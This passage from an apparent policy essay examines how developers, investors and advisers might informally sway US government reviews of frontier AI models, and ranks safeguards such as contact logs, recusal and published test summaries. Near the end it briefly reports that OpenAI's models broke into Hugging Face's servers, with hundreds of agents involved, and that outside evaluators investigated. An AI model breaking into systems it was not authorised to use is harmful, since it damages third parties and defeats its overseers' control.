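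Another objection is that Congress cannot give private people power over others unless the government stays in charge. In 2024, the D.C. Circuit found that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the case. *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article by Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, reports that FINRA then changed its rules and that a federal district court rejected the brokerage's broader challenge in April 2026. A private body with real government supervision might therefore survive a court challenge.

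But Frazier (2026) argues in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* that this supervision would bring back the approvals, appeals and delays that a private regulator is supposed to avoid. An early SEC chairman described the government's role in self-regulation as keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door. By 1975, Congress had given the SEC much more power to approve and rewrite the private regulators' rules.

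Supervision would also let developers influence decisions privately again. Thomas accepts that the president would control the supervising agency through the power to dismiss its leaders. If that agency could overturn the private board's decision on a model, a developer that lost before the board could call the White House and ask for help.

Frazier would instead create several private testing bodies for different risks, each under an existing agency. These bodies could test models and recommend fixes, but the government would decide whether to block a release. This might protect the testers from pressure, but a president could still ignore their findings after a phone call.

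### Influence through a board seat

A self-regulatory body would formalize some of the industry's influence. Developers would have votes and could propose rules openly, so they would have less need to call officials. Others could see which rules the companies supported and raise objections.

FINRA's record suggests that this could still favour the industry. Thomas notes that its board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry, but critics such as Senator Elizabeth Warren say FINRA serves brokerages better than investors. Kahn cites a study by SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms that bring securities cases. In its first year with the power to restrict high-risk brokerages, FINRA restricted none, although SLCG thought at least 13 qualified.

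The danger may be greater in AI. Hoefer points out that FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, while an AI body might begin with a handful. If five developers funded the body equally, losing one's support could cost it a fifth of its budget. Thomas would reduce this dependence by charging companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. He would also give independent members a majority, but most of the industry members would have to approve each one. That could keep out anyone likely to be tough on developers.

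Private contact between developers and the body's staff would continue unless Congress restricted it. The staff would not be federal officials, so sections 207 and 208 would not normally apply to them, and a developer's executive could take a staff member to dinner without registering as a lobbyist. The usual definition of informal influence would not cover this, because the staff would not be making a government decision. But if their decision could keep a model off the market, the public would have the same reason to want a record of the conversation as it would if they were officials.

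Hassabis published his plan for anyone to criticize, but he also promoted it in private talks with the administration. Axios quoted him as saying that "the noises I've been hearing are very positive". He may well be right that outside testing is needed, but he runs one of the companies that the new body would test.

### Talent, delay and the president's authority

The strongest practical objection to waiting periods is that they make it harder for governments to recruit people who could earn much more elsewhere. The studies of utility commissioners and legislators give this objection some support. A ban on joining one developer would deter fewer recruits than a ban on the whole industry, and the government could pay testers while they waited. Thomas thinks a private regulator would need to pay good AI engineers about $1 million a year, which he says Congress would never allow for civil servants.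 That salary would also make a job at a developer less tempting.

Delay is a stronger objection to some safeguards than to others. A new board with several levels of appeal could easily take more than 30 days to decide about a model. Frazier suggests setting fixed deadlines for agency reviews and letting Congress decide whether a developer could release a model under temporary safeguards during an appeal. A ban on private contact need not cause delay, because a company can send its argument in writing and the agency can publish it the same day, except for details of unfixed flaws.

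One objection to independent decision-makers is that they weaken presidential accountability, since voters elect the president, not a panel of experts. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in the *Slaughter* decision that the power to dismiss officials keeps them "accountable to the President, and the President to the people", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. Law and Long's electricity data give the argument some support, since household prices were nearly 5 percent lower in states where voters elected the commissioners than in states where politicians appointed them.

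This is a good reason not to give a private board the final word on a frontier model, but it does little to justify keeping the president's conversations with developers secret, because voters cannot judge a decision properly if they don't know who asked for it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. Congress could therefore probably limit private contact with the officials who review a model, even if the president could still dismiss them. Limiting whom the president talks to would be much harder.

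## Which safeguards would matter for a frontier AI release decision

Safeguards that work for patents, electricity prices or drug approvals may not suit the review of a frontier model. Officials have only weeks to decide, few people understand the tests, the results are secret, enormous sums are at stake, and there is no public standard for when a model is safe enough. These conditions make a private conversation more likely to affect the outcome.

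### Why a model review is easy to influence

Executive Order 14409 gives the government at most 30 days with a model, but officials can act much faster. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive on its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit seeking the government's review rules. The directive barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it shut off both models worldwide. Only people who can already reach an official by phone could object within 90 minutes.

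The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the department apparently acted because another company had warned it of a way around the models' restrictions. If that company competes with Anthropic, it stood to gain from the warning, though the warning may still have been accurate.

CAISI receives $10 million a year, which ABC News puts at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer, which also counts a loan to CAISI, says the British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps design the government's classified tests, has lost a third of its staff, according to the Brennan Center. When so few people can judge a test result, a caller can discredit it by casting doubt on just one or two of them.

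Protect Democracy notes that two leading developers were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, in what could be some of the largest offerings in history. If investors valued a developer at $1 trillion and delaying a model reduced that value by 1 percent, the owners would lose $10 billion, a thousand times CAISSI's annual budget.

The government's threshold for reviewing a model is also classified. In an article on the order, the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* points out that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Brennan Center adds that nobody knows what happens if the 30 days run out before the tests are finished, or while the government and the developer still disagree. Officials are easier to persuade when they have no rule to apply, and outsiders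 have no standard for judging the officials' decision.

### The halt on publishing test results

In June 2026, Trump administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told CAISSI, then called CAISI, to stop publishing reports on the models it tested. A Wall Street Journal report, summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, described the halt as a pause while the government put the new executive order into effect. The office could still test models and share its findings inside the government.

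There are reasonable arguments for the halt. Officials were increasingly worried that people would use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a detailed report on how testers got round a model's safeguards could help others do the same. There is no evidence that developers asked for the halt, and OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI only the week before.

But the halt applied to CAISI's public reports in general, not just to dangerous details. Senator Budd, a Republican, pointed out in a letter that CAISI had used such reports to warn businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", which would leave room to withhold instructions that an attacker could use.

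The halt also makes private influence harder to detect. If CAISSI's findings are secret, an official can clear a model that the testers thought was dangerous after a phone call, and only the government and the developer will know. Publishing the findings would let everyone see that the official had ignored them.

### Who gets a model early

Developers used to decide which companies could try a powerful model before its general release. In July 2026, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* that the White House was taking over this decision. One of its two unnamed sources said developers would need explicit government approval for each partner.

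A White House official denied that the government approves releases, telling CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". This accurately describes the executive order, which rules out mandatory licensing, but it is less convincing as a description of what happened in June. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's statement that it had limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request and had told the government who was in the group. OpenAI was free to refuse, but two weeks earlier it had seen what the government could do to a rival when Anthropic had to withdraw its models.

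The Center for American Progress leans left, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the voluntary scheme as licensing in practice.

Early access to a new model lets a company find and fix flaws in its software before attackers have the same tool. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reports that membership of the "trusted partner" group is among the most sought-after in corporate America and that nobody outside the administration understands the rules for getting in. Without a clear application process, companies have a strong incentive to use personal contacts. Nobody has shown that a company got onto the list this way, but it would be very hard to tell without published criteria or a list of members.

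The administration also showed its rules for reviewing models to only some of the people they affect. On August 4, officials presented the framework to more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026). The administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of these conversations, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). The framework is not classified, but when asked why the public couldn't see it, an official said that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Protect Democracy. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the framework was still unpublished on October 13.

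One detail became public the day after the meeting, when *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the review will not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This is an odd gap in a safety review, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which were all at the meeting, had campaigned against early limits on open models. They may have won the exemption, or officials may have decided independently that a review would only push users towards Chinese models. A written explanation of the exemption would help outsiders judge which is more likely.

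More than two dozen groups, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that national security may justify withholding parts of it, but warns that showing it only to the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture". By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the letter warns of an opportunity for capture, since nobody can yet compare the framework with the public interest.

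### Testers who report to the White House

In October 2026, a White House official told The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Cairncross, who had helped stop the office's publications, and to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. The official blamed the move on problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November, ABC News carried an Associated Press report in which two unnamed former officials said CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

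Moving the testers closer to the president could give them more influence by making them harder for senior officials to overlook. They had little influence in June. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government's action took it offline, but that senior officials and business leaders then fought over the decision without paying much attention to the results. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council pushed for terms friendlier to the industry.

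The people whom executives call would also be supervising the tests, so an aide who wanted a model released could ask for a milder report instead of having to overrule a harsh one. The informality makes this risk worse because CAISI still appears to be part of the Commerce Department, and a tester under pressure may not know whether the person applying it has any authority. If Trump formally moved the office, Congress could ask who was in charge and what instructions they had given.

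### A 30-day review, day by day

In the case of the imaginary model that can help users break into hospital networks, CAISSI's testers have confirmed the danger by day 10 of the review and recommended a three-week delay while the developer improves its safeguards. On day 12, an investor who holds $300 million of the developer's shares phones the White House chief of staff and says that the testers are exaggerating and that a delay would help China. On day 20, a part-time technology adviser who also has a stake in the developer sends the chief of staff a memo that calls the tests unrealistic. On day 28, the White House tells the developer that the government does not object to the release, although the testers have not changed their minds.

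If officials must update a contact log within two days, the investor's call on day 12 becomes public by day 14, leaving the testers and outside experts 16 days to answer it. If CAISSI has also published a summary of its tests, the experts can judge the investor's claim of exaggeration. Recusal does not affect the investor, who holds no office, and would matter only if the chief of staff had a stake too. A cooling-off period would apply only if the investor had recently left the government. A rule requiring written reasons has no effect yet, because nobody has decided anything.

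On day 20, recusal should prevent the memo unless the adviser has a waiver. If the adviser claimed to be writing as a private citizen, the memo would belong in the contact log. Officials would have to apply both rules together, because a log that covers only people outside the government would miss an adviser who claimed to be acting officially. A cooling-off period has no effect while the adviser is still in office. Readers could use the test summary to check whether the memo describes the tests CAISSI actually carried out.

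On day 28, a written decision matters most, because overruling the testers is not necessarily wrong. If the developer fixed the flaw on day 26 and showed the chief of staff the proof, the White House can explain this in two sentences, and the testers can confirm it. If the only reason is that a delay would help China, readers can see from the log that the investor made the same argument on day 12. The test summary would show that the White House had overruled the testers. Recusal would keep out any official with a stake in the developer, and a one-year ban on joining the developer would weaken the temptation for an official who hoped to work there.

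If the White House publishes its reasons on day 28, critics have only two days before the 30 days end. That is enough time for a senator or a newspaper to respond, but rarely for a court. To give critics more time, the government could stop considering new arguments after, say, day 23, except for evidence of a danger or a repair, and publish its decision by day 25.

These safeguards would work the same way if the investor owned shares in a rival and wanted a longer delay, or if the White House overruled testers who had found the model safe.

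### Which safeguard covers which route

| Route of influence | Contact log | Recusal | Cooling-off period | Written reasons | Test summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An executive, investor or donor calls an aide | Reveals it | No effect | No effect | Exposes a weak argument | Shows whether the decision went against the tests |
| A part-time adviser with shares sends a memo | Reveals it if the log covers advisers | Prevents it, unless there is a waiver | No effect | Exposes a weak argument | Helps others check the memo |
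| A former tester coaches a developer | No effect | No effect | Prevents it only if the rule bans the job as well as contact | No effect | No effect |
| A tester hopes to join the developer | No effect | Applies once they negotiate | Weakens the motive | Little effect | Lets other testers compare results |
| A White House aide presses the testers | No effect | Applies only if the aide has a stake | No effect | Little effect | Reveals it only if the testers control the text |
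| A rival reports a flaw | Reveals it | No effect | No effect | Shows what officials relied on | Shows whether the flaw was real |

Coaching by a former tester is the hardest form of influence to block because it leaves no trace in the government's files, so changing the test questions is still the most practical defence. Pressure on testers from inside the White House is almost as hard to detect. To guard against it, the testers would need to sign their own summary and publish it on a fixed day, before any senior official had decided what to do about the model.

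### Ranking the safeguards

The order below is a reasoned judgement, since nobody has tested any of these safeguards on frontier model reviews. It depends most on how many routes of influence a safeguard covers, then on its cost and how easily people could evade it.

| Rank | Safeguard | Coverage | Cost | Ease of evasion | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Published test summary | Wide | Low, if testers leave out dangerous details | Hard, if testers control the text | Judgement |
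| 2 | Contact log | Wide, but misses talks between officials | Low, with some loss of candour | Moderate, through private phones | Some evidence, from White House reviews of agency rules |
| 3 | Written reasons | Wide, but only at the end | Low | Moderate, because officials can give a respectable reason that isn't the real one | Judgement |
| 4 | Recusal and divestment | Officials and advisers, but not the president | High where experts are scarce | Easy, if waivers are common | Some evidence, from votes on drugs |
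| 5 | Cooling-off period | Former officials, and serving ones who want a job | High, because it deters recruits | Moderate, through behind-the-scenes advice | Most evidence, from states and Congress |

The test summary comes first because it lets outsiders detect informal influence without knowing who called whom. If CAISI recommends a delay and the model comes out the next day, something other than the tests decided the release, and people can ask what it was. But the summary depends on the testers' honesty, and a lenient tester would write a reassuring one that nobody had reason to question.

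The cooling-off period comes last even though researchers have studied it most. They have found that such rules change where former officials work, but also that fewer people want the jobs and some officials find ways around the rules. Either problem would be hard for CAISSI to absorb. Kratsios told a House hearing that he wanted talented people to come for "tours of duty" in government, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. People who plan to leave after two years will care a great deal about where they can work next. The case for a long waiting period would be stronger if Congress gave CAISSI the power to block a model.

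Recusal would rank higher if the government had more experts. It also matters more than the table indicates when one official makes the final decision alone.

The contact log should matter most to people who object to private access to officials even when it changes nothing, because it is the only one of the five safeguards that would let the public see who had that access.

### Would any of them have changed May 2026?

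Probably none of the five safeguards would have stopped Trump from cancelling the signing ceremony on May 21. A log entry two days later would have come after the cancellation. No model was under review, so CAISI had no relevant test summary to publish.

A recusal rule had the best chance of stopping the call from David Sacks, because he was still an official. But it is unclear whether it would have applied to him after his share sales and waivers. An ordinary cooling-off period would not have applied, because he had moved from one advisory post to another without leaving the government. A stricter cooling-off period, starting when he gave up the AI job eight weeks before the call, would have barred the call, but it would also have barred him from advising on AI as co-chair of PCAST.

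Written reasons would have been more useful in June, when the review window was cut from 90 days to 30. The Brennan Center reports that Sacks dropped his opposition after the cut. This strengthens the case that his intervention changed the order's content as well as its date, although officials may have had their own reasons for a shorter window. Publishing those reasons would have let people compare them with what Sacks wanted.

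A standing instruction to White House staff would be simpler and might have done more on the day itself. When an outsider or part-time adviser objects to an order at the last minute, staff would tell the officials in charge of it and let them answer before the president decides. Three hours was enough time for that. But an official said that nobody knew about this call, so the instruction would have worked only if Trump had mentioned the call or asked for a reply.

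### Outside evaluators and auditors

Developers also make release decisions, and an investor who cannot reach the White House can try to influence the company's board instead. Pressure on a board is outside the definition of informal influence, but safeguards inside a company affect what officials and the public can find out.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups publish independently, within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential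 information and ask them to delay publication.

These evaluators can partly make up for the government's silence. After OpenAI's models broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited METR and another research organization, Redwood Research, to investigate. According to Protect Democracy, they reconstructed the attack from about 1,300 transcripts and found that some 700 AI agents had taken part. They published their analysis on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own report. A White House aide could not have toned down their findings as easily as those in a CAISSI report. But the work took about six weeks, longer than a 30-day review, and it examined a past incident the public already knew about.

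A request to delay publication could matter more than a redaction, because a report published after the model's release cannot affect the release decision, even if nothing was redacted. Evaluators could protect themselves by agreeing on a fixed publication date in advance and marking each of the developer's redactions.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because bank examiners have legal authority, while Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators. METR has said that it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator still depends on the developer for the access it needs to do its work.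 Its staff may also hope to work for a developer, like the Moody's analysts who later joined investment banks.

Illinois will go further than these voluntary agreements. From 2028, large frontier developers there must have an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit can show whether a company followed its own safety framework over the past year, including when investors were impatient, but it cannot be used to decide whether a particular model should be released next week.

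The word "independent" will need careful interpretation. If developers choose and pay their auditors and can replace them every year, auditors who want to keep the work have reason to be lenient. A state could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors itself, setting multi-year terms, or barring auditors from selling other services to the company. The rules can also be loose, as in Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which let evaluators certify themselves. A federal law that overrode state rules could end the Illinois requirement before the first audit.

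### Bills before Congress

Executive orders are easy to undo, so the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues for legislation that would bind the next administration as well as this one. Several bills deal with parts of the problem.

In June 2026, the House science committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363, a bill that would put CAISI into law. It appears to be the bill that Transformer calls the AI Security and Innovation Act. FedScoop reports that it would give CAISI $20 million a year, although its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the job needs closer to $100 million. The bill would also require a study of whether to move CAISI out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, perhaps as a separate agency within the Commerce Department. The law would make it harder for a president to abolish CAISI, but officials could still ignore its findings.

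Obernolte and Lori Trahan also drafted a larger bill, the Great American AI Act. According to Transformer, one section would have CAISI license and oversee the organizations that audit frontier models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. Licensing would at least stop a developer from hiring a friendly but unqualified firm.

The SEER Act would tighten the rules for part-time advisers. In the imaginary review, it would help with the memo on day 20 but not with the investor's call on day 12, because the investor has no government post.

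In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), five Democratic senators asked how the administration records the changes it demands from developers, including informal demands that come with a threat of export controls. They also asked which officials make these decisions and how a company can appeal. A record of demands would be closer to a contact log, but it would cover only what officials tell companies. Congress would have to add what companies, investors and rivals tell officials.

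Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both houses, and they will not need a new law to call officials to testify about private contacts. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, already wants to examine whether intelligence contractors' donations to Trump's ballroom were connected to contracts or access to officials, according to Government Executive.
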